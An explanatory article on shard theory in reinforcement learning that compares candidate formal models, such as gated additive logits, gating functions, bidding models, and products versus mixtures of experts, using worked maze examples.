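# Formal models of shards as context-gated contributions to action selection

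## Shards, policies and the case for a formal model

Shard theory is a hypothesis about what an agent, whether a neural network or a person, learns from reinforcement learning. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022. On their account, training gives an agent many influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one goal that it pursues everywhere. Each shard is active only in some situations, and the agent's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strongly. Pope and Turner described the theory in words. Several kinds of mathematics, most of them older than the theory, could make it precise, but they imply different behaviour when two shards are active at once.

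### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent is in a state $s$. For a mouse in a maze, the state might consist of the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The agent takes an action $a$, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward $r$, such as 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives each action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more probable.

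A neural network usually arrives at these probabilities in two stages. It first computes an unnormalised score for each action, the logit $z(s,a)$, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{z(s,b)}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two actions' logits is the logarithm of the odds of one against the other, so raising one logit by 1 multiplies that action's odds against every other action by about 2.72.

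The Q-function is a different kind of score. It gives the reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the mouse is certain to reach the cheese on its fifth step, the value is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Unlike a logit, which only helps determine how probable an action is, a Q-function is a prediction and can be wrong. Anyone writing a shard as a term in an equation has to decide which of these quantities the term belongs to.

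In common policy-gradient methods, reward sets the direction and size of each change to the network's weights. This procedure doesn't require the trained network to represent reward or aim at it. Shard theory starts from this distinction between the signal that trains an agent and whatever the trained agent pursues.

### What the theory claims

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, published a short summary titled *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). It describes shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that reinforcement events form. In its example, a person's reward circuitry fires at the sight of a friend's smile. Credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier computations to strengthen, then reinforces the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then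 come more readily in similar situations.

"Shard" is a broader term than "value". Few people would list doughnuts among their values, but many have a doughnut shard. Some shards may be little more than reflexes, because a shard doesn't have to be a small agent with its own beliefs and plans.

Advocates have explained context dependence in more detail than their other claims. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, reinforcement strengthens a computation in the specific context where it ran, and the computation runs again only when a new situation is similar in the relevant respects. Most shards would therefore be inactive most of the time. But networks can generalise to situations quite unlike the old ones, and one situation may resemble several old ones and activate several shards together, in which case their strengths matter. Turner and colleagues have written of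 submodules whose voting power varies with context, which implies that a shard's influence can take many values between none and full.

Active shards can conflict. A baby with one shard for juice and another for company may go back and forth between the bottle and an interesting adult, which would be odd for an agent with a single fixed ranking of outcomes. Shards can also form coalitions. The usual example is a drinker who carefully avoids bars but drinks heavily once a glass is on the table. Several other shards together steer the drinker away from situations that would activate the shard for alcohol.

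Pope and Turner also describe shards as bidding for plans. A juice shard may bring a memory of juice to mind instead of pushing directly for an arm movement, because recalling juice has previously made the agent more likely to carry out plans that ended in juice. This version of the theory needs a world model, a learned ability to predict a plan's results, and it makes a shard's activity depend on imagined situations as well as present ones. A formalism for it must therefore represent much more than one in which shards only push towards the next action.

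*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* defines a shard by its origin in reinforcement, as a set of computations that were useful in steering towards a similar kind of reward in the past. They need not be useful now, since the reward may have changed. But credit assignment is imprecise and also strengthens useless actions that happened to come shortly before a reward. These actions become part of the agent and influence its decisions, but under this definition they belong to no shard. A formal model can either drop the usefulness condition and count every learned influence, or keep it and accept that shards do not account for the whole policy.

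### Why people asked for mathematics

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022. In March 2026, the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* still took them as the statement of the theory to assess. Chan found no precise definition of a shard in the existing writing and no procedure for picking shards out of a given agent. The theory also left open what form a bid takes, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has and how the bids combine into an action. Chan asked for a formalism, even a toy one, arguing that it would help people explain the ideas and make progress on them. Garrett Baker also objected to the lack of a formal model in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, arguing that without numbers it is hard to prove any explanation in terms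 of shards wrong. Baker then sketched a model in which shards spend bids.

The most pointed exchange took place in 2023, in the comments on a forum version of Krakovna and Kramar (2023), *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. The paper studied how training affects an agent's incentives to seek power, and assumed that a trained agent learns a reward function drawn at random from all those for which its behaviour during training was optimal. Turner objected that real trained networks do not work this way. Krakovna answered that a utility function is at least a well-defined object, and asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function restricted to one context, or something else.

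Turner replied that it is better to be informal and right than formal and wrong. Krakovna answered that informality makes it hard to tell who is right. Turner's argument did not define words like "motivation", and nothing Krakovna had read ruled out treating shards as subagents that have utility functions and switch on in certain contexts. Before seeing the results, Turner had predicted that a network trained to find cheese in the top-right region of mazes would tend to go to that region and would search for cheese more strongly once there. Turner cited this as a prediction that anyone could grade, but agreed that shard theory as a whole needed more precision and gave that as the reason for studying the maze network.

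Both had a point, since an unclear theory can still produce a clear prediction. But this prediction follows from the broad idea that agents learn to pursue things that accompanied reward in training, and any rule for combining a pull towards cheese with a pull towards the corner could fit it. Its success therefore provides little evidence about how shards interact.

A third participant in the exchange pointed out that a policy can be optimal for some reward function even if no part of the network computes reward. Finding several influences on a decision therefore does not refute the older view that an agent maximises one quantity. Turner accepted that a suitable reward function can nearly always be found after the fact, but argued that the hypotheses should be compared by how much probability each assigned to the behaviour in advance.

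The same flexibility is a problem for shard theory. Chan has remarked that almost any policy can be split into fragments, including the policy of a perfectly rational planner. For any logits $z$ and any scores $u$, $z = u + (z - u)$, so a split into two "shards" always exists. Such a split is informative only if the model restricts what the parts may be, for instance by requiring that each part keep its form across many situations or correspond to something identifiable inside the network.

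In *an ml interpretation of shard theory*, Beren Millidge described shards as loosely coupled, relatively independent subnetworks, each of which implements a behaviour that earned reward in the past. Each becomes active to the degree that the current state resembles the states that led to reward. The subnetworks then compete through a normalising function such as softmax, so a larger share for one action leaves less for the others. Millidge was less sure what a coalition could be in such a network, but guessed that it might involve mutual excitation, in which the early stages of one circuit feed another, so that the two tend to be active together and may eventually merge.

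Millidge described two alternatives to this reading. In the first, the network would do most of its computation on the input side, analysing the state, comparing it with past situations and selecting a single action to output. Any separate parts would be rival interpretations of the situation ("perceptual shards"), and no competing signals for different actions would reach the output. In the second, the network would be one big circuit with no separable parts, and every reward event would slightly alter all of it.

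Millidge's evidence was mixed. In image-recognition networks, features at one layer tend to depend on many features at the layer below, which fits the one-big-circuit view. In language models, researchers had isolated fairly distinct circuits for specific tasks, such as working out which name in a sentence is the indirect object. Millidge knew of almost no studies that looked inside reasonably large networks trained by policy gradients, the kind the theory is mainly about. The three pictures also place different demands on a formalism. A sum of separate action scores could describe the mechanism of the modular network. For the one big circuit, the same sum could at best be a convenient summary of behaviour, and there would be no reason to expect that removing one term would leave the others intact.

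### A mouse at a fork

A small example brings out how much the verbal theory leaves open. A mouse stands at a fork with three actions available. One path leads to the cheese, another leads to the corner of the maze where cheese used to be, and the third is acceptable on both counts. Two influences bear on the choice, and each, if it alone controlled the mouse, would produce these probabilities:

| | To the cheese | To the corner | Shared path |
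|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese influence | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Corner influence | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Each influence favours its own target over the shared path by a little more than two to one, and over the other influence's target by seventy to one. With the shared path's logit set to 0, the cheese influence gives logits of about 0.88 for the cheese and −3.37 for the corner. For the corner influence, these two values are swapped.

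Two readers of the theory wrote down conflicting rules for what the mouse does when both influences are active. In a footnote, Chan supposed for illustration that each shard has a single logit, that a softmax turns these logits into probabilities, and that the agent acts according to one shard chosen with those probabilities. Under that rule the mouse takes the shared path 29% of the time, however the weight divides between the two influences, because each gives that path a probability of 0.29. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* instead has every active shard produce log-probabilities for all the actions, which the network adds up before applying the softmax. If both influences count in full, the shared path becomes the most likely of the three actions, because one influence or the other nearly rules out each alternative. Both rules are fair renderings of "several shards influence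 the decision", but an experimenter could tell them apart by observing enough mice at enough forks.

The same questions apply to every candidate formalism:

- What does an inactive influence do? If the maze contains no cheese, the cheese influence might drop out altogether or might score all three actions equally. Equal scores make no difference to a sum of logits, but an average of probabilities would move towards one third for each action.
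- How does strength vary? The context might supply a gate, a single number that scales the whole influence up or down, or it might also change which actions the influence favours.
- How do influences interact? Their effects might add up on some scale, or one influence might suppress or amplify another, as talk of coalitions suggests.
- Does the formalism represent plans? An influence that scores only the next step cannot bid for a route, or for what lies at the end of it.
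- How does learning change it? A reward for eating cheese could strengthen the cheese influence, widen the range of contexts that activate it, or alter the corner influence too if the two share parts of the network.
- What observation would refute it? For Baker's bidding model, the discussion of *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* gives two: that no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's behaviour, or that the only function which does so is a list of every situation with the agent's move written beside it.

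## Additive contributions to action logits, scaled by context

The simplest candidate gives each influence its own score for every action, scales those scores by a gate and adds the results. If $i$ runs over the influences, the logit of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$z(s,a) = \sum_i g_i(s)\, u_i(s,a)$$

The contribution $u_i(s,a)$ is the amount by which influence $i$, at full strength, raises or lowers the score of action $a$. The gate $g_i(s)$ is a number that sets how strongly the influence counts in state $s$, and it does not depend on the action. At 0 the influence drops out of the sum, at 1 it counts in full, and at 0.5 its effect on every action is halved.

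Since adding to a logit multiplies odds, the odds of action $a$ against action $b$ are

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \prod_i e^{\,g_i(s)\,[u_i(s,a) - u_i(s,b)]}$$

Each influence contributes one factor, whatever the others do. For the mouse at the fork, the cheese influence multiplies the odds of the cheese path against the shared path by about 2.4, and the corner influence multiplies them by about 0.034. The gate acts as an exponent on the factor. At a gate of 0.2, the corner influence's 0.034 becomes 0.51, a mild discouragement where there had been a near veto. (The same policy is a renormalised product of the influences' separate policies, each raised to the power of its gate.)

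Suppose that the mouse smells cheese, and that the fork only faintly resembles the mazes where going to the corner paid off. The cheese gate is 1 and the corner gate is 0.2:

| | Cheese influence × 1 | Corner influence × 0.2 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the cheese | 0.88 | −0.67 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| To the corner | −3.37 | 0.18 | −3.19 | 0.02 |
| Shared path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

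Under the cheese influence alone, the mouse would take the shared path 29% of the time. Adding a corner influence at a fifth of its strength raises that to 44% but hardly increases visits to the corner. The corner influence mainly makes the mouse avoid the cheese path, because its contribution to that path's logit is strongly negative. With both gates at 1, the mouse would take the shared path 86% of the time.

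### Kinds of gate

The equation does not specify how the context sets the gates. The simplest gate is a switch that is either 0 or 1. Two switched influences with fixed contributions allow only four policies at the fork: indifference between the paths, each influence's own policy, and the policy with both at full strength. The probabilities in the table are not among these. A switch could still approximate them on average if the corner influence were on during some visits and off during others. An experimenter would therefore have to hold the situation constant before concluding that the gate is graded.

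Engineers already use graded gates in mixture-of-experts networks, which combine the outputs of several sub-networks, called experts, and weight each according to the input. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) writes the output as a weighted sum, the same form as the equation above, and describes two common ways to compute the weights. Both start from an affinity score $m_i(s)$, which measures how well the input suits expert $i$:

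$$\text{sigmoid: } g_i(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i(s)}} \qquad\qquad \text{softmax: } g_i(s) = \frac{e^{m_i(s)}}{\sum_j e^{m_j(s)}}$$

A sigmoid gate depends only on its own influence's affinity, whereas softmax gates sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. If the affinities of the cheese and corner influences are 2 and 0, the sigmoid gates are 0.88 and 0.50 and the softmax gates are 0.88 and 0.12. If the corner's affinity then rises to 2, both sigmoid gates are 0.88, but both softmax gates are 0.50, so the cheese influence becomes much weaker even though its affinity hasn't changed. In a strange maze where both affinities are −4, the sigmoid gates fall to 0.02 and the mouse is almost indifferent. The softmax gates stay at 0.50, and the mouse behaves exactly as it would if both influences suited the situation perfectly.

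Independent gates therefore fit the verbal theory better, since the theory allows most or all shards to be nearly inactive at once. The actions still compete for probability in the final softmax, which is the competition Millidge described. Competition between influences for a fixed total strength is an additional assumption.

Some engineering evidence suggests that sigmoid gates work better than softmax gates. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (Pham, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks that send each input to only a few experts can suffer from "representation collapse", where some experts dominate and others go almost unused. Earlier researchers blamed this on the competition that softmax gates create. The language model DeepSeek-V3, which uses sigmoid gates, also outperforms DeepSeek-V2, which uses softmax gates, but a comparison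 between two generations of a model is weak evidence about any one component.

Pham and colleagues also prove that in some cases it takes far more data to recover the experts behind a softmax gate than those behind a sigmoid gate. However, their model averages the experts' probabilities instead of summing logits. It must therefore divide the sigmoid values by their total to make the weights sum to 1, so raising one expert's gate value still lowers the other experts' weights. A sum of logits is one of the few settings where gates can be fully independent, because the softmax over actions comes afterwards and the gates themselves need no normalization.

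### Baker's doughnuts and mirrors

Garrett Baker's bidding model, in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, is mainly a proposal about gates. An agent has one shard that favours eating doughnuts and another that favours being thin. Each has a bidding power that depends on the context:

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
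| Doughnut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

Several contexts can hold at once, and Baker considered either adding or multiplying a shard's bids across them. If there is a doughnut in the room and another next door, the doughnut shard has 10 + 5 = 15 bids under addition and 10 × 5 = 50 under multiplication, while the thinness shard has 2 and 1. Baker left open how bids turn into an action, but if each shard's chance of deciding were its share of the bids, the doughnut shard would decide 88% of the time under addition and 98% under multiplication. Oddly, addition also gives the thinness shard another bid for each extra doughnut context, because an entry of 1 is neutral in a product but only 0 is neutral in a sum.

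The bids are too large to use as gates on logits of ordinary size. With a gate of 15, an action that the doughnut shard favours by one logit would have odds of more than three million to one. The additive model therefore needs a rule for converting bids into gates, and the choice of rule affects behaviour as much as the choice between adding and multiplying.

Baker also asked whether two doughnuts in a room should count twice, and thought that each further doughnut probably adds less than the one before. A doughnut next door might likewise add fewer than 5 bids when there is already one in the room, because it gives the agent little new information about which computations lead to reward. A sigmoid gate levels off in this way without any special rule. Suppose the affinity is −4 with no doughnuts and each doughnut adds 2. With zero to four doughnuts, the gate is 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and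 0.98. Each doughnut multiplies the gate several-fold while it is small, roughly as in Baker's multiplicative version, but makes almost no difference once the gate is near 1.

Baker hoped to settle such questions by experiment, and proposed an environment made of a grid of rooms, each containing a doughnut, a mirror, both or neither. The agent can move in four directions or eat. Eating a doughnut brings an immediate reward of 1 and a penalty of 10 several steps later, but no reward if the agent saw itself in a mirror less than four steps before. Avoiding a room with a doughnut might earn 0.5. Baker regarded these rewards as a rough first attempt and wanted a reward function that would reliably produce a chosen set of shards and contexts, so that researchers could study how the contexts combine.

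For an agent in a maze, the candidate shards might be one for cheese and one for the top-right corner, with distance from the cheese or time since the start as the context. A failure to compress the agent's behaviour is the more useful of the two observations that would refute such a model, because some function from contexts to bids will always fit if it can be long enough. Baker answered "Basically, yes" when asked whether shards are also supposed to be farsighted maximisers of expected utility, which would stop people from explaining arbitrary behaviour by a shard's bid. That requirement would constrain the model a good deal, but it would exclude the reflex-like shards that the verbal theory allows.

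### A test of additivity

A more direct test needs only two influences, A and B, that an experimenter can switch on and off separately, and two actions. Let $L$ be the log-odds of the first action against the second. Everything else in the situation supplies a baseline $c$, and the influences shift the log-odds by $d_A$ and $d_B$. If contributions add on the logit scale, the four conditions give

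$$L_{\text{neither}} = c, \quad L_A = c + d_A, \quad L_B = c + d_B, \quad L_{\text{both}} = c + d_A + d_B$$

so that

$$L_{\text{both}} - L_A - L_B + L_{\text{neither}} = 0$$

The left-hand side is the interaction between the influences. Suppose the agent takes the first action 50% of the time with neither influence on, and 80% of the time with either one alone. The log-odds are then 0, 1.39 and 1.39, so the additive model predicts log-odds of 2.77 with both on, a probability of 94%. Adding the two increases of 30 percentage points would instead give 110%. If the baseline were 20% and each influence alone raised it to 50%, the same model would predict 80% with both on.

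If the measured probability in the first case were 0.80 instead of the 0.94 the model predicts, the interaction would be −1.39. An agent that picked one of the two influences at random and acted on it would produce this result. A probability of 0.98 would make the interaction about +1.1, as one might expect if the influences formed a coalition and amplified each other.

A nonzero interaction doesn't by itself show that the contributions fail to add. Suppose A and B must share a total gate of 1, and each gets all of it when it is on alone. With both on, each has a gate of 0.5, so the log-odds are 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 and the probability is 0.80. Random selection would give the same probability, but with competing gates the equation still holds. The three-way fork is more informative because gates of 0.5 would send the mouse down the shared path 63% of the time, whereas random selection would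 leave that figure at 29%.

The test also assumes that each switch changes only one influence. Removing the cheese from a maze, for instance, may change which corridors look open, and that could affect the corner influence. If the experimenter can only count choices, the results also have sampling error. In the example, 100 trials in each condition would give the interaction a standard error of about 0.6, which is small enough to distinguish 0 from −1.39 but too large to detect a weak coalition. An experimenter with access to a network can avoid this error by reading its logits directly.

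With three or more actions, a similar test can check whether context changes only the strength of an influence. If a gate scales the whole contribution, varying the gate changes all the logit differences in fixed proportion to one another. As the cheese gate rises from 0 to 1 with the corner influence off, the cheese path's logit goes from 0 to 0.88 and the corner path's goes from 0 to −3.37, and their ratio is the same at every point in between. If the ratio differed between contexts, context would be changing what the influence favours as well as its strength.

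### When the equation has content

Almost every neural network satisfies the additive equation, so finding that a network's logits are a sum is no evidence that it has shards. The last layer of a typical policy network is linear. It multiplies the activation of each hidden unit by a weight for each action and sums over the units. If we call the activations gates and the weights contributions, a network with 256 units in its last hidden layer has 256 influences. Language models, including transformers that generate text, have the same form. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, write the probability of the next token as a softmax over the product $\mathbf{f}(x) \cdot \mathbf{g}(y)$, where one vector depends only on the preceding text $x$ and the other only on the candidate token $y$. This product is a sum with one term per dimension, and models of this kind with real-valued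 inputs can approximate any conditional distribution if they have enough dimensions.

The test of additivity is still informative because it concerns two particular switches. Some hidden unit may respond only when both the cheese and the corner are in view. The logits are then still a sum over hidden units, but the interaction between the two switches is no longer zero. A defender of the additive model could add a third influence whose gate opens only when the other two are active. One such addition might be a real discovery, but a model that allows them freely can fit any result. With 10 switches and two actions, the additive model has 11 numbers to fit, a baseline and one for each switch, while a model with an influence for every combination has 1,024, one for each condition of the experiment.

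The number of terms must therefore be small compared with what they have to explain. Rodríguez, in notes on statistical models of choice, points out that any $J-1$ linearly independent attributes can exactly reproduce the overall proportions of choices among $J$ options, and recommends using far fewer. At a single fork with three paths, two attributes are enough, so freely chosen gates could make the cheese and corner influences match any probabilities. If the gates can't be negative, these two influences could never make the shared path the least likely of the three, but a serious test still needs many forks or many more actions.

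"Few terms" can be made precise when each influence contributes the same list of action scores in every state, scaled by a weight that depends on the state. Consider the table of logits with a row for each state and a column for each action. If the model has $n$ influences, every row is a weighted sum of the same $n$ lists, so the table has rank at most $n$. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) uses a related definition for text. A model has logit rank $d$ if every such table, with any opening passages as rows and any continuations as columns, has rank at most $d$.

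Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured how closely real models meet this condition. They took up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations from ordinary text and recorded the model's logits for likely next tokens after each combination. Low-rank tables approximated these logits well for a wide range of models. The structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early. The linear output layer doesn't fully explain it, because that layer limits the rank only for a single next token.

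The components were also reusable. Golowich and colleagues expressed the row for one prompt as a weighted sum of rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, then generated a coherent continuation of the first prompt by querying the model only on the others. This is strong evidence that a sum can compress a network's behaviour, but much weaker evidence for shards. The approximation error fell gradually, following a power law up to rank 500, so it did not indicate a particular number of influences. The method also neither keeps the weights positive nor ties components to a history of reward.

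To describe shards, the model also needs stable contributions and predictable gates. An experimenter could estimate the contributions in some mazes, hold them fixed and test whether changing only the gates explains behaviour in other mazes. Training history should constrain how the gates respond to context. Advocates of shard theory cite experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. They attribute the obedience to deference reinforced in similar situations, and would be surprised if a chihuahua had the same effect. If the network itself works this way, removing one influence inside it should also leave the others' contributions intact.

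### Gates and contributions that behaviour cannot separate

Doubling a gate in every context and halving the matching contribution leaves every action's probability unchanged. A gate of 0.2 for the corner influence therefore has no meaning without a unit. The mouse example defines a gate of 1 as the strength at which the influence alone produces the probabilities in its column. The strengths of two shards can instead be compared by their effects on the log-odds of the same two actions. Comparing one gate across contexts needs no unit, as long as the contribution stays fixed. If the contribution can change with the state, the factor that rescales the gate can change too, and even the statement that a shard is five times as active in one room as in another loses its meaning.

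Adding a constant to all of an influence's scores in a given state also leaves the action probabilities unchanged. One can remove this freedom by setting one action's score to 0 or, as Golowich and colleagues do, by subtracting the average over actions.

Much more troublesome is the freedom to mix influences. Marconato and colleagues build on earlier proofs that if two models of the same dimension give identical probabilities, and their vectors vary enough to fill the space, then their internal vectors agree only up to an invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation can blend the components as well as rescale them. For two influences, one example is

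$$g_1 u_1 + g_2 u_2 = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{2}\,(u_1 + u_2) + \frac{g_1 - g_2}{2}\,(u_1 - u_2)$$

For the mouse with gates 1 and 0.2, the right-hand side has a "compromise" influence that favours the shared path, with a gate of 0.6, and a "cheese rather than corner" influence, with a gate of 0.4. This pair gives the same probabilities as the original pair, so we can't tell from the mouse's choices at this one fork which pair is real.

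Observations in other contexts help distinguish the two descriptions if the model restricts the gates. When the corner influence is stronger, $g_1 - g_2$ is negative, so a rule against negative gates excludes the second description. A preference for inactive influences also favors the first description. When there is no sign of the corner, the first description has gates of 1 and 0, while the second has two gates of 0.5. The claim that most shards are inactive most of the time is therefore a claim about agents that can also help decide which decomposition is right.

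Restricting the form of the parts can also remove the ambiguity. For their averaging model, Pham and colleagues require that the experts differ from one another, that each expert's logits be linear in the input, and that one option serve as the zero point. They prove that, under these conditions, only one set of gates and experts can produce a given set of probabilities. No comparable guarantee holds for a sum of logits whose parts can be arbitrary functions of the state, so identifying those parts also requires evidence from inside the network.

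### Near-duplicate options

Softmax also imposes the restriction that, if the scores stay fixed, the odds between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available. This is R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) states it as a rule in which each option has a positive value $v$, and its probability is $v$ divided by the total value of the available options. Softmax is the same rule with $v = e^z$.

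The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 why this can't be right in general. In the version that Gul and colleagues give, a traveller offered a train and any one of three differently coloured buses chooses the bus 60% of the time. If colour makes no difference, then with all three buses available the traveller should still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20% of the time. But under Luce's rule each bus is worth 1.5 times as much as the train, so the train's share falls to 18%.

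The mouse has the same problem. If the maze has a second, almost identical path to the cheese, and the cheese influence gives both paths the same score, the mouse takes one of them 82% of the time, up from 70% with only the first. The probability that it takes the shared path drops from 29% to 17%, although it has no new reason to avoid that path.

Gul and colleagues propose choosing among attributes before choosing among options. If the bus attribute has a value of 3 and the train attribute a value of 2, the traveller chooses to take a bus 60% of the time and then picks one of the three buses at random. An additive model can get the same result for exact duplicates by subtracting the logarithm of the number of duplicates from each one's logit. With two identical cheese paths, each logit falls by 0.69, and the mouse again takes one of the two paths 70% of the time.

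Options that share only some of their attributes are harder to model. Gul and colleagues describe a choice among three airlines, one that flies to two equally attractive destinations and two that each fly to a different one of them. A traveller who cares only about the destination chooses the larger airline 75% of the time when one smaller airline is available, and 50% of the time when both are. Luce's rule, fitted to the two-airline choices, predicts 60% when all three are available. Counting duplicates doesn't fix this, because no two of the airlines are the same.

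A network that receives the layout of the maze as input can learn to lower the scores of redundant paths, so it need not obey Luce's axiom across different forks. The axiom must hold only if contributions stay the same when the set of options changes, which is nearly the same as the requirement of stable contributions. The additive model has to relax that requirement slightly. It can let an influence's scores depend on the other available actions, but only through a rule for grouping similar actions that the experimenter specifies in advance.

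Near-duplicates can also distort the estimated scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, studied the standard method for fitting a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers, a common step in training language models. When annotators disagree, no single set of scores fits all the comparisons, and the fitted ranking follows each answer's average win rate against the other answers in the dataset. Adding near copies of one answer therefore changes the rewards of the others. Procaccia and colleagues corrected this by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. If different influences govern different choices a mouse makes, an experimenter who fits one fixed set of scores to those choices could make the same mistake, because the estimates would depend on how many similar forks the experiment included.

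## Products and mixtures of policies

Each influence defines a policy of its own, $\pi_i$, which the mouse would follow if that influence acted alone at full strength. The score $u_i(s,a)$ equals $\log \pi_i(a \mid s)$ plus a constant that is the same for every action and so makes no difference. One line then turns a sum of gated scores into a product:

$$\sum_i g_i(s)\,\log \pi_i(a \mid s) = \log \prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{g_i(s)}$$

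Exponentiating and dividing by the total over actions, $Z(s)$, gives a product of experts. A mixture of experts averages the probabilities instead, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1:

$$\text{product: } \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{g_i(s)} \qquad\qquad \text{mixture: } \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Readers of shard theory have written down one rule of each kind. Chan's illustration, in which one shard at a time controls the agent, is a mixture. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* proposes adding log-probabilities, which gives a product.

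Both forms are older than shard theory. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained several networks so that each learned to handle part of the training cases. On a task of telling vowels apart, the procedure split the problem into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2000) proposed multiplying the experts' probabilities instead. Each expert can then handle a single constraint, and the product rules out anything that violates any of the constraints. Hinton noted that samples from a product are hard to generate. This hardly matters at a fork with three actions, where $Z(s)$ has three terms, but a product over whole routes through twenty such forks would have about 3.5 billion terms.

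For the mouse at the fork, the plain product multiplies 0.70 by 0.01 for each target and 0.29 by 0.29 for the shared path, then divides each result by the sum of all three. Setting both gates to 0.5 instead gives the renormalised geometric mean of the two policies.

| | To the cheese | To the corner | Shared path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, both gates 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Product, both gates 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
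| Mixture, equal weights | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.29 |

### Veto, compromise and agreement

Under the mixture, the mouse heads for one of the two targets 71% of the time, even though each influence nearly rules out one of them. An influence in a mixture can't veto an action that another influence favors. With a weight of 0.5, the cheese influence guarantees the cheese path a probability of at least 0.35, even if the corner influence gives that path a probability of zero. In a product, a zero from any influence with a positive gate makes an action impossible. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a learned influence can only come close to a veto, and a small gate weakens its effect further.

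The product therefore favours a compromise, while under the mixture the mouse follows one influence at a time and alternates between them over many visits. A mixture gives each action a probability between the lowest and highest that the separate influences give it, so the shared path, which has a probability of 0.29 under both influences, keeps that probability whatever the weights. A single well-measured probability of 0.6 for that path would rule out all such mixtures, if the experimenter has measured the two separate policies correctly.

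In a product, the same two values of 0.29 can lead to very different results, depending on what else the influences favour. If both were cheese influences with identical policies, the mouse would take the cheese path 85% of the time under the plain product and the shared path 15%, so agreement would make it more decisive than either influence alone. A mixture of the two would keep the cheese path at 70%. The geometric mean, whose gates sum to 1, would do the same, so the sharpening comes from gates that sum to more than 1.

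The effect of an influence with no preference also depends on how the policies are combined. Suppose the corner influence gives each path a probability of one third because nothing in the maze resembles the old corner. The plain product leaves the cheese influence's policy unchanged. In an equal mixture, the cheese path falls from 0.70 to 0.52 and the corner path rises from 0.01 to 0.17, so the mouse often goes to a corner that neither influence favours. A mixture can avoid this only by giving the irrelevant influence a weight of zero. The geometric mean has a smaller effect than the mixture, lowering the cheese path to 0.57 and raising the corner path to 0.07.

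The difference between products and mixtures matters a great deal if most shards are inactive most of the time. In an agent with a hundred shards, only two of them relevant, a product could add up all hundred sets of scores without harm if the other ninety-eight give every action the same score. A mixture would need a gating mechanism that identifies all ninety-eight as irrelevant.

### Choosing once or at every step

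The usual way to sample from a mixture is to draw one influence according to the weights and then draw an action from that influence's policy. The mouse could draw a new influence at every step, or draw one at the start of an episode (a single run through the maze) and keep it until the end. The two procedures give the same probabilities at the first fork but can lead to very different routes.

In one example, the mouse starts in the middle of a straight corridor, with the cheese five steps to the left and the corner five steps to the right. One influence always steps towards the cheese and the other always steps towards the corner. If the mouse follows the same influence throughout, it reaches that influence's target in five steps. If it instead chooses an influence at random before each step, with equal weights, it takes 25 steps on average to reach either end. When each target is ten steps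 away, the figures are 10 and 100.

A product can dither in the same way. No direction in the corridor is a compromise, so with equal gates the product also gives each direction a probability of one half. Persistence depends on both the rule for combining influences and how the gates change over time. If the cheese gate rises as the mouse gets nearer to the cheese, each step towards it makes the next one more likely, and the mouse soon settles on a target under either rule. Emanuel Todorov proved that in one class of control problems, a redrawn mixture can be exactly optimal if its weights change from state to state.

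Two identical forks in a row would show whether the mouse keeps the influence it drew at the first fork or draws again. A mouse that takes the cheese path at the first fork is under the control of the cheese influence with probability 0.986. If it keeps the influence it drew, it takes the cheese path at the second fork with probability 0.69. If it draws again, the probability is 0.355, the same as at the first fork. But a network that computes its output from the current state alone has no memory of an earlier draw, so it can stick to that draw only if the state itself differs, as the mouse's position does in the corridor.

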